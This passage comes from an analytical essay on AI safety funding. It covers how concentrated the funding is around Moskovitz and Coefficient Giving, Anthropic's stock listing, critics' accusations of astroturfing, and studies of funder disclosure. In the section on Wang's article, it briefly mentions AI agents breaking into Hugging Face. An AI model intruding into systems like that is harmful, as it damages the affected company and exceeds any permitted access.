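Trace is useful for looking up who has paid a particular group, but less useful for measuring each funder's share of the money. Its totals cover many years, so a new donor barely changes them. Trace also includes animal welfare grants, because Manifund imported all of Coefficient Giving's records. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, and that the totals for funders that don't report their giving are guesses. For example, Trace lists $47 million for AISTOF but itemises only 9%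 of it.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer critical of the AI safety movement, published a funding map in October 2026 that puts Coefficient Giving at about 71% of $2.9 billion. This is very close to Manifund's share for 2025, but the match may be a coincidence, because the map combines projected money with money already given. If a donor supplied 80% of the last $2 billion and will supply 50% of the next $1 billion, the combined share is 70%, which is too low for the past and too high for the future.

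### The same money by organisation, donor and fortune

Manifund's list mostly shows which organisation handled the money, not who paid. For example, Tallinn paid for all of the 2025 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the field's best-known alternative to Moskovitz. In 2026 Tallinn paid $34.1 million and Moskovitz paid $29.0 million. SFF's total rose by about $29 million between the two years, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

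Counting by original donor means adding that $29 million, and the roughly $5 million he tentatively planned for Lightcone Commons, to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. The sum is 56% of the 2026 total. This assumes that all of Coefficient Giving's AI money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, which overstates their contribution a little. If other donors supplied a tenth of it, the couple's share would be 50%.

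Another way to count the donors is by the source of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two main funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic.

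| What one counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money handled by Coefficient Giving | 72% | 54% |
| Money from Moskovitz and Tuna, if all of Coefficient Giving's AI money is theirs | 72% | 56% |
| Money from all these investors in Anthropic or OpenAI | 84% | 77% |
| Money from the same investors, without Moskovitz and Tuna | 11% | 21% |

When funding is grouped by the source of each donor's fortune, the field looks only slightly less concentrated than it did a year earlier. Counting Moskovitz and Tuna as AI investors is harsh, because he made his fortune at Facebook and could presumably fund a lot of AI safety work without Anthropic. But the share from AI investors has nearly doubled even in the last row, which leaves the couple out. Much of the money that reduced the field's dependence on them came from donors whose wealth depends on AI companies.

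The true figures could be higher, because Longview doesn't publish its clients' names and some of them may work at those companies.

### What happened to the couple's Anthropic shares

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake is now worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit.

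The transfer deals with one conflict of interest, since the couple can't get richer by funding work that helps Anthropic. But it doesn't show whether AI safety groups depend on Anthropic's share price. They do if the nonprofit will spend the money on AI safety, because a fall in the shares would reduce what it could give, but not if it will spend everything on other causes, such as malaria. The description of the nonprofit would fit the Good Ventures Foundation, one of Coefficient Giving's affiliates or another organization.

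Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Like Tallinn's call for a moratorium, this is some evidence that he doesn't put the investment first.

Coefficient Giving has a clearer rule for new investments. In October 2026 it announced that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Coefficient Giving wants its AI policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in the companies they affect. Outsiders can see who gets the shares, and the recipient isn't an AI safety group. The couple could achieve most of this for the older stake by naming the nonprofit and what it funds.

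### Anthropic's listing and $40 billion a year

Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That sum is about 60 times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund and matches employees' gifts of equity.

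The money may take a while to arrive because many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that, according to the company's filing, the founders' promises are voluntary and not legally binding.

Anthropic's shares closed at around $97 on their first day. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that they fell below the offer price within five days of the debut. The founders' pledge, worth about $131 billion at the first day's close, lost roughly $19 billion in less than a week.

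Alexander Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year in new giving comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors who spent 10% of that each year would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The forecast covers every cause, from malaria to universities, and OpenAI does not appear to have listed yet.

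If 5% of this $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get another $2 billion a year, more than the total on Manifund's list for 2026. The effect on how concentrated funding is would depend on how the new donors gave the money.

| How new donors give $2 billion | Share paid by Moskovitz and Tuna | Share handled by Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, or through new organisations | 27% | 26% |
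| All through Coefficient Giving | 27% | 78% |

Either way, the couple would pay for about a quarter of the field instead of more than half. But if all the new donors used Coefficient Giving, its staff would handle a larger share of the funding than they did in 2025.

Berger has said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, but that he doesn't expect it to have an "overwhelmingly dominant role". He also told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Still, Smith described it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations that people expect to handle most of the new money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the team behind a public database of funding opportunities, also predicted that established funders would absorb much of the incoming money and that small projects would still struggle to reach them.

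New donors who want to do something different will find few grantmakers to hire. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams. The two counts probably use different definitions, but Coefficient Giving must employ a large share of AI safety grantmakers.

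### Donors who work for the companies under scrutiny

A hundred Anthropic employees would be a hundred original donors, each free to give to whichever group they liked. Many would also know each other, own shares in the same company and have similar opinions about what AI safety requires.

This matters most for groups that assess AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do those reviews. Transformer reported this in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* and also guessed that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the money. Transformer has a stake in the subject, since its main funder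 is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.

Grantees differ in how they treat money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. A group with such a rule can't use much of the new money to reduce its dependence on older donors without weakening the rule that makes its work credible. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In early 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

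The same question arises with donors who don't work at an AI company. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies on safety, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply friendly, but objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. That seems a fair criticism, because although a tough rating is good evidence that nobody softened it, readers also need to know who could influence later ratings.

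Astralis, an alternative for donors and grantees, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and says that no single donor dominates its fund. Refusing that money should make its grants unusually useful to groups that investigate those companies, though it doesn't stop Astralis's donors from owning AI shares.

### A common fall

Having many donors protects a group only if they don't all stop giving at once. The Herfindahl index can't detect this risk because it treats every donor as separate. Let *H* be the index and *r* the correlation between changes in any two donors' giving. If every donor's giving is equally unstable, the donors protect a group as well as

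1 / (*H* + (1 − *H*)*r*)

equal and unrelated donors would. With equal donors, this becomes the formula that gave the Senate aide's number of independent opinions.

| Donors | Unrelated (*r* = 0) | Partly linked (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 list (*H* = 0.54) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| The 2026 list (*H* = 0.33) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Twenty equal donors (*H* = 0.05) | 20 | 1.9 |

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI safety donors, but if it were, for illustration, 0.5, twenty donors would protect a group slightly less well than two unrelated ones. Adding more donors of the same kind would help very little, but adding one whose money came from a field such as farming or insurance would help more.

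It's probably lower. Very rich people don't usually cut their giving in line with their share prices, and Tallinn gives away such a small part of his fortune that he could lose most of it and keep giving. The losses would also differ from those at FTX, where bankruptcy put past grants at risk. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic equity, even if the whole industry collapsed.

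Employees with one large holding are more exposed to a fall in its value than billionaires are. Someone who planned to donate $2 million in spring and then lost half of it might reasonably decide to buy a house first. AI safety groups that hire now in expectation of such gifts could run short of money even if they have never received any.

### How the steps compare

The table applies the four tests to AI safety funding as it stood in late 2026.

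| Step | Who pays | Who decides | Could grantees survive? | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on one funder's share | More donors, if the limit counts original donors | Other donors gain power over the budget | Better where a limit applies, but the largest grants have no known limit | Very little, as most limits are private |
| Tallinn's programmes | Tallinn, and now Moskovitz | Twelve recommenders in 2026, within limits set by managers and funders | Helps small groups more than large ones | Donors, grantees and amounts |
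| Advisers | More donors, mostly unnamed | Donors can refuse, but advisers choose what to offer | Better, if donors would stay without the adviser | Almost nothing |
| Pooled funds and shared rounds | Varies, often unclear | Separate teams or evaluators | Depends on who fills the pool | Usually who decides, rarely what each donor paid |
| New name and funds | Still mostly Moskovitz and Tuna for AI | The same staff | Little change so far | Some donors' names, but no amounts |

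Advice to donors and limits on a funder's share can both bring in more money from other people. Tallinn's programmes and the pooled funds do more to change who chooses the grants. Coefficient Giving's new name mainly prepares it to accept money from other donors, and there is little sign of that money yet for AI safety.

These steps don't explain the whole fall in Coefficient Giving's share, and most of the diversification probably came from people who got rich or became worried on their own. On Manifund's figures, other funders' giving grew by about $695 million between 2025 and 2026. About $430 million of that came from the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic, Astralis and Jan Beckers's foundation, and none of them seems to have started giving because of a cap, a match or a new name. The $430 million is a little too high because Manifund has no 2025 total for Astralis, which had already started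 making grants.

Longview accounts for another $140 million, which is the best argument that one of these steps worked. But some clients might have given the money without Longview's advice.

The steps have had less effect on whether large grantees could survive without Coefficient Giving. Its new grants average about $35 million a year for Redwood and $23 million a year for Epoch AI. Replacing both would take about $58 million a year, nearly as much as SFF's entire 2026 main round. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets, partly so that they can use new donors' money well. This will look far-sighted if those donors come, but until then the larger budgets make the grantees more dependent on their largest funder.

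Coefficient Giving now asks for active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator, so more of its staff can get grants approved, though they all work for the same organisation. SFF's managers have meanwhile become more cautious. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's rounds, said in September that it had not forwarded some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFF also asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It named four of them, and two of those, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, have received SFF money.

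Outsiders can still see SFF's donors and amounts, but they can see less of Lightcone Commons' funding than before. In July, Lightcone Commons' tentative list of funders added up to about $24 million. By November it expected to distribute about $45 million in the first round, but its website gave amounts only for the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors. Moskovitz might have given the original $5 million or several times that.

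Small donors have also lost some of the more public ways to give. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, around the time Longview wound down its public fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes donations from anyone but had published none of its grants by November.

A list of funders can make a grantee look more diversified than it is, even when nobody is trying to mislead. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that FAR AI had secured over $30 million in 2025 and named five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. SFF's matching pledge to FAR AI that year was worth up to $719,000. The AI Safety Fund's latest grants averaged about $450,000, and Schmidt's 2025 grants about $400,000. Unless FAR AI received far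 larger grants than other grantees, those three supplied perhaps $2 million together, and most of the rest came from Coefficient Giving or the Georgetown centre. FAR AI could clear this up by listing the amount each funder gave, as Epoch AI does.

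## Whether critics and the public see less concentration

Critics of AI safety groups name more donors than they once did, but few have concluded that the money is less concentrated. Most still trace it to Moskovitz and treat the other donors as part of his network. In 2026, several critics began to describe that network as Anthropic's.

### Attacks before the change of name

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately accused some AI safety advocates of serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the advocates saw the accusations as an attempt to intimidate critics.

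In November, Sacks went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Her article appeared in Fortune eight days before Open Philanthropy changed its name.

Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. Besides Moskovitz and Tallinn, the donors included Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy by far the largest funder and said the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

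The $1 billion figure is plausible. Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to AI safety by then, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds totaled about $146 million, so less than $300 million would have had to come from other donors.

Sacks's claim about what the money achieved is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in each. A better test would be whether American opinion changed as the donations grew, and whether people adopted the donors' particular worries.

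Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. He also thought the groups were more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it supported nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits of AI.

Around the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and NBC News and pays their salaries. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven the year before. The article named four funders (Open Philanthropy, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Future of Life Institute and SFF) and called them "a network of tech donors".

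That description is partly fair. Open Philanthropy had supplied much of the EA Infrastructure Fund's budget, while Tallinn pays for most of SFF's grants and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A group that listed all four as donors therefore had supporters who were connected to each other. But Moskovitz and Tallinn have separate fortunes, and different people evaluate their grants.

The Washington Examiner wrongly said that Moskovitz ran Open Philanthropy. He sat on its board, and Alexander Berger was its chief executive. The article also explained the fellows' gloomy stories by noting that negative headlines attract more readers. For that reason, an editor would want such stories whoever paid the reporter.

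So critics had noticed several funders even before the rebrand. They didn't regard a longer list as reassuring.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X warning about AI. The thread had 173 million views by September 25, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Attacks on AI safety groups rose sharply right after he posted it.

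Kevin Bass posted one of the most detailed critiques on X on September 14 (kevinnbass, 2026). He described an "Anthropic Network" with the testing group METR at its centre. He said Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that METR and the others needed Anthropic to succeed because the foundation funded nearly the whole network, and he concluded that METR was on Anthropic's payroll.

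That last charge is false as stated, because METR refuses money from AI companies. The other charges are harder to dismiss. The couple's spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, so Bass may be right that it was the foundation. If so, the shares might make up about half of the foundation's assets, since it held $7.94 billion before the transfer.

But the same sum weakens his argument. A foundation with roughly $8 billion in other assets would survive Anthropic's collapse, though it would be much poorer and might cut its grants. That gives anyone who depends on the foundation a real conflict of interest, but a much smaller one than being on the company's payroll.

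Three days later, the Washington Examiner returned to the subject in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which described the backers of groups that warn about AI as allies of Anthropic. Less than a year earlier, the newspaper had called Tarbell's backers "tech donors". The word "allies" fits Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn if it means investors, but it fits less well if it means people who share the company's goals, since Moskovitz and Tallinn have both called for AI development to slow or stop.

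The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) blamed a wider range of groups. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, compared AI safety to the field that fights disinformation on social media. It described a "reinforcing system" in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret alarming incidents, philanthropists pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. Investors in the AI companies also fund groups that assess those companies.

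Each part of this system exists. For example, Tallinn invested in Anthropic and also funds SaferAI, which rates the company. But a self-reinforcing system doesn't need anyone to coordinate it, and the same description would also fit medicine, where companies pay for trials, researchers publish alarming results and regulators gain powers after a scandal. Whether the alarm is justified depends on the incidents.

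Wang alleged coordination in an October 29 article in the Stanford Review. He traced Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two nonprofits behind the open letter from 1,300 AI company employees, to effective altruist money through several routes.

| Link that Wang drew | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, was a director at Longview, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Hedley's time at Longview began in 2024 |
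| Steven Adler, another leader of Guidelight, gave to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds | Adler was paying the committee, so this shows shared aims but no money from Anthropic to Guidelight |
| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | The institute promotes faster technological progress, an odd origin for a campaign to slow AI |
| SFF is one of Encode's financial supporters | A direct link, which Encode itself disclosed |

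Wang also wrote that two congressmen who introduced AI bills after the July break-in at Hugging Face had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly. He cited totals from the website OpenSecrets, which attributes gifts by a company's employees and political committee to the company.

The links show that the people behind the letter move in the same circles as many AI safety donors. They don't show who had the idea for the letter, or that anyone needed a donor's encouragement to sign it a week after AI agents had broken into another company.

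Moskovitz remained the main target for other critics. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* put him at the centre of a class of funders that also included Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. It described safety groups and intermediaries as fronts that "launder donor intent". It attributed $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving and tied Moskovitz to $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats.

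The New York Post used the same research to argue that "doomers" had been spending a fortune. It said the network had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post about the coverage, called this deceptive.

It was at least badly misleading. Donors had promised but not yet spent about 86% of the combined $43.7 billion. Most of what Coefficient Giving has spent went to causes such as global health. If the $3.9 billion covers all its grants, the $580 million it had given to AI safety by November 2025 is about 15% of the total. American charities also can't donate to candidates, so the political gifts must have come from Moskovitz and Tuna personally.

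### Did the target move?

| Critic | Date | Funders named | How the critic connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and Weiss-Blatt, reported by Roytburg | November 2025 | Moskovitz (the largest), Tallinn, Buterin, Bankman-Fried | A small circle of effective altruists |
| Washington Examiner | Autumn 2025 | Open Philanthropy (the largest), EA Infrastructure Fund, Future of Life Institute, SFF | "A network of tech donors" |
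| kevinnbass | September 2026 | Good Ventures | One network that depends on Anthropic's shares |
| Crozier | September 2026 | "Allies" of Anthropic | One company's supporters |
| Foundation for Freedom Online | September 2026 | AI companies, their investors, wealthy donors | A system that reinforces itself |
| Wang | October 2026 | Coefficient Giving, SFF, the FTX Future Fund, Anthropic | One coordinated movement |
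| Bull Moose Project | 2026 | Moskovitz (at the centre), Hoffman, Hastings, Bankman-Fried | One funder class with many fronts |

Critics target Anthropic more than they used to, but mostly alongside Moskovitz rather than instead of him. Even Bass's "Anthropic Network" depends on money from Good Ventures, and Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 funding map showed Coefficient Giving with by far the largest share.

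The new name probably had little to do with any of this. It was almost ten months old when the attacks surged, and Coxon's resignation explains the timing far better. Anthropic had also become a more natural target by then, because it was about to go public and had become the main funder of Public First, whose political committees back candidates who favour AI safety. Critics could therefore point to a real connection between Anthropic and the politics of AI safety.

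The new name also did not hide who funded Open Philanthropy. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another attack on Tarbell, said that Open Philanthropy had rebranded and that it existed to spend Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Critics had described it in roughly the same way under the old name. This description understates the other donors' contributions, though for AI safety the difference is probably small.

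Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* listed the same four Tarbell funders as the Examiner, then said that most of the money came from Coefficient Giving. This is plausible, since Tarbell names Coefficient Giving as its largest donor. If it is right, the author wasn't misled by the number of funders and considered how much each one gave, as a careful reader should.

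Some critics would object however AI safety groups were funded. Josh Marshall, who writes from the left, described rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as one "nexus" in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026). He said they were everywhere, among both the people building AI and those warning about it. A group could replace Moskovitz with a hundred small donors and still belong to that nexus, because shared ideas connect its members.

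### More funders, more links

Adding funders can make a field look more coordinated in a diagram of its funding. If ten groups get all their money from one foundation, the diagram has ten lines, and each of the 45 pairs of groups has one funder in common.

Now each group keeps the foundation and adds two more funders, picked at random from seven others, so the diagram has 30 lines. Every pair of groups still shares the foundation, and pairs share an average of 4/7 additional funders. The number of shared-funder links therefore rises from 45 to about 71.

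Every group in this example depends less on the foundation than before, but a critic can now draw far more connections. The number of connections would fall only if some groups stopped taking the foundation's money entirely. Recruiting funders who support nobody else in the field would at least avoid adding new ones, but few such funders exist, and advisers like Longview tend to send their clients to groups that other funders already know.

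Intermediaries create another kind of link between organizations because they have their own staff and histories. Wang could connect Guidelight to FTX only because Longview had once employed Hedley and taken Bankman-Fried's money. Wang couldn't have made that connection if Hedley had worked for a single rich donor instead.

Even money from an entirely different source can draw criticism. When Foundation for Freedom Online criticised METR for working with RAND, it pointed out that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government. That income makes RAND less dependent on Moskovitz, but the foundation used it as evidence of a link to government power.

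A second donor can also bring a conflict of interest that the first didn't have. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objected to Tallinn's support for SaferAI partly because he was a board observer at Anthropic. The article compared this to an early investor in a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates the drug.

### Conservative messengers and the charge of astroturfing

The reasons for matching funders to a group's politics also apply to choosing messengers. But Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, shows how matching messengers to an audience can attract the accusation it might have prevented.

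More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed the campaign's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. But effective altruists had helped to start it, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies wondered whether the campaign was astroturf.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement and complained that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal had incorporated it in California without announcing its ties to effective altruism.

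Hiding a campaign's origins and faking its support are separate complaints. If the founders kept quiet about where the campaign came from, conservatives have good reason to feel misled. But a campaign is astroturf only if its support is fake, and Bannon is not known for endorsing causes he dislikes. A critic can't prove astroturfing from the founders' backgrounds. They would have to show who paid for Humans First and that its supporters wouldn't otherwise have held the views they signed up to.

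The episode also suggests that choosing a messenger for political reasons carries a risk that choosing a funder for financial reasons doesn't. Conservatives who might only slightly discount a think tank's work because Moskovitz paid for it may stop trusting the same argument entirely if they learn that effective altruists recruited conservatives to make it.

### The groups' replies

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told the Washington Examiner that donors had no say over the fellows' work and that host newsrooms kept complete autonomy. Like Horizon's reply in 2023, his answer addresses whether donors direct the fellows' work, but not how fellows are chosen. Tarbell says it picks fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideology. Even so, donors who worry about AI have paid for more reporters to cover it.

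Tarbell also publishes a list of its donors, with a size range for each gift. It lists SFF and the Future of Life Institute at between $100,000 and $1 million each. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers about the connection.

Critics have used such disclosures in their criticism. The Examiner quoted Tarbell's own list, and Wang relied on pages that Encode and the Forecasting Research Institute had published. A group that hid its donors would have given them less evidence to cite. But openness answers the charge of deceit, and even Amuse on X admitted that Tarbell doesn't deny where its money comes from.

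Transformer, a news site that Tarbell publishes, gave much the same answer to Nathan Leamer, who leads the pro-industry group Build American AI. Leamer had accused Transformer's staff of taking money from organisations on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. Transformer printed his statement in full in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* and told readers where to find its list of donors.

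Other groups and their defenders argue that sharing a funder doesn't mean taking orders from it. The best evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups that the Bull Moose Project had called fronts. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using its safety reputation to win over investors.

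The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution. Irving's signature is the most telling because Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start. By Bass's reasoning, that gave him a strong incentive to protect Anthropic's share price, but he attacked the company at a very bad time for it.

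This is strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't control these groups, but weaker evidence that they are independent of Moskovitz. He wants Anthropic to slow down too, so a grantee that criticises the company isn't defying him. A better test would be whether a grantee could attack something he cares about and keep its grant.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has come closer to criticising its own side. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argued that pro-safety political committees were hiding their donors behind a nonprofit that doesn't have to name them. By contrast, the main industry committee, Leading the Future, disclosed all of its donors. The article probably displeased some people in the social circle of Transformer's donors.

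Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported the growth of AI safety political spending in October. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reported that by November 6, committees on the side of AI safety and the related populist movement had spent $44.4 million on the midterms, against $27.9 million for the technology industry's side. Charities can't pay for this kind of campaigning, so capping their budgets and pooling grant rounds doesn't spread the spending across more funders or make it more visible.

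### Who spread the attacks

Some defenders made the same accusation against their critics. Johnston, writing for Model Republic, collected more than 10,000 posts on X using AI tools and keyword searches. He identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each line of attack spiked after Coxon resigned.

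Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for the industry. They included people connected with Leading the Future. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. Johnston thought the charge of running a coordinated influence campaign applied equally to the accusers and their targets.

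He searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them. This is a good way to find the loudest accounts, but it doesn't measure how common the attacks were. He didn't do the same for accounts that praised Coxon, so he can't tell from his count which side was better organised. He also found many posts from people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left, and he agreed that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism.

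Johnston also has a side in this argument, since Model Republic is a project of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. The motives of people who repeat a claim don't make it false, so an accurate account of who funds Tarbell is still accurate if Andreessen shares it.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) describes something closer to astroturfing. For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X had posted links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Its author, Philip Dowdell, concluded that a marketing company had probably paid the influencers. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI.

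If Dowdell is right, these were paid endorsements that looked like the influencers' own opinions. Tarbell's fellows, by contrast, work for editors who know who pays the fellows. However, the evidence of payment is circumstantial for most of the 80, and one labelled advert doesn't prove that Build American AI paid for the rest.

### What officials and voters think

Hostile articles are good evidence of what critics say, but they don't reliably show what policymakers or the public believe, because an article can circulate widely among people who already agree with it.

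Sacks was making the accusation from the White House in 2025. In September 2026 the White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But many lawmakers were calling for regulation during the same weeks, according to Johnston. Some of them must have seen the attacks and either not believed them or decided the funding didn't matter.

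Voters seem to have been thinking about things other than who funds AI safety. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These figures fit Adelstein's point that people's concerns about AI aren't mainly the billionaires' concerns, because a voter can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills without having heard of Moskovitz.

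The figures don't show whether voters know who funds AI safety groups, or would care if they did. Sacks saw a single plot, but Gage's less hostile guide separates AI safety from AI ethics and from two kinds of populism. It still treats AI safety as one faction, which is probably about right, because a group with ten new funders would remain in that faction if it kept arguing for the same laws.

### Experiments on hidden and disclosed funders

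Psychologists and political scientists have studied nearby questions by showing people the same kind of message with different information about who was behind it.

Cho, Martens, Kim and Rodrigue (2011), in *Astroturfing Global Warming*, had students use climate change websites styled as either a grassroots environmental group's or a corporate front group's. Students who used the front group's site became less certain about what causes global warming and about the human role in it. A front group can therefore succeed by creating doubt, without persuading anyone of a particular view.

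Pfau and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested what happens when somebody exposes a campaign's hidden sponsor. The campaign worked at first, but exposure wiped out the sponsor's gains and damaged its reputation. This is a reason for AI safety groups to name a large donor before a critic does.

Disclosure can reduce the effect of a message even when nobody has lied. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) reports an experiment on election adverts in which attacks from unknown groups worked better than the same attacks from a candidate. Telling people about the groups' donors removed the advantage.

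These results don't directly apply to Moskovitz. An oil company profits if people doubt climate science, whereas he has given up the profit on his Anthropic shares and would presumably lose money if regulation hurt AI companies generally. People may judge a philanthropist less harshly than a company with something to sell. Or they may not distinguish between the two, if they object to a very rich person paying.

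The experiments also compared hidden sponsors with known ones, which is a different question from whether five funders earn more trust than one. A direct test could give people the same report on AI safety from an invented think tank and change only the note about its funding:

- One donor paid for everything.
- Five unrelated donors each paid a fifth.
- Five donors contributed, but one of them paid 80%.
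- Five funds each paid a fifth, and one donor had filled all five.

If people trusted the last two think tanks as much as the second, listing more donors would improve a group's image without making it more independent. If people trusted the last two no more than the first, donors would gain from a longer list only if it reflected a real change in who paid.

If 40% of people trusted the think tank with one donor, the study would need about 1,530 people for each version, or roughly 6,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Repeating it with congressional staff would also be useful because they have more practice at asking who paid for a report, though recruiting 6,100 of them would be difficult.
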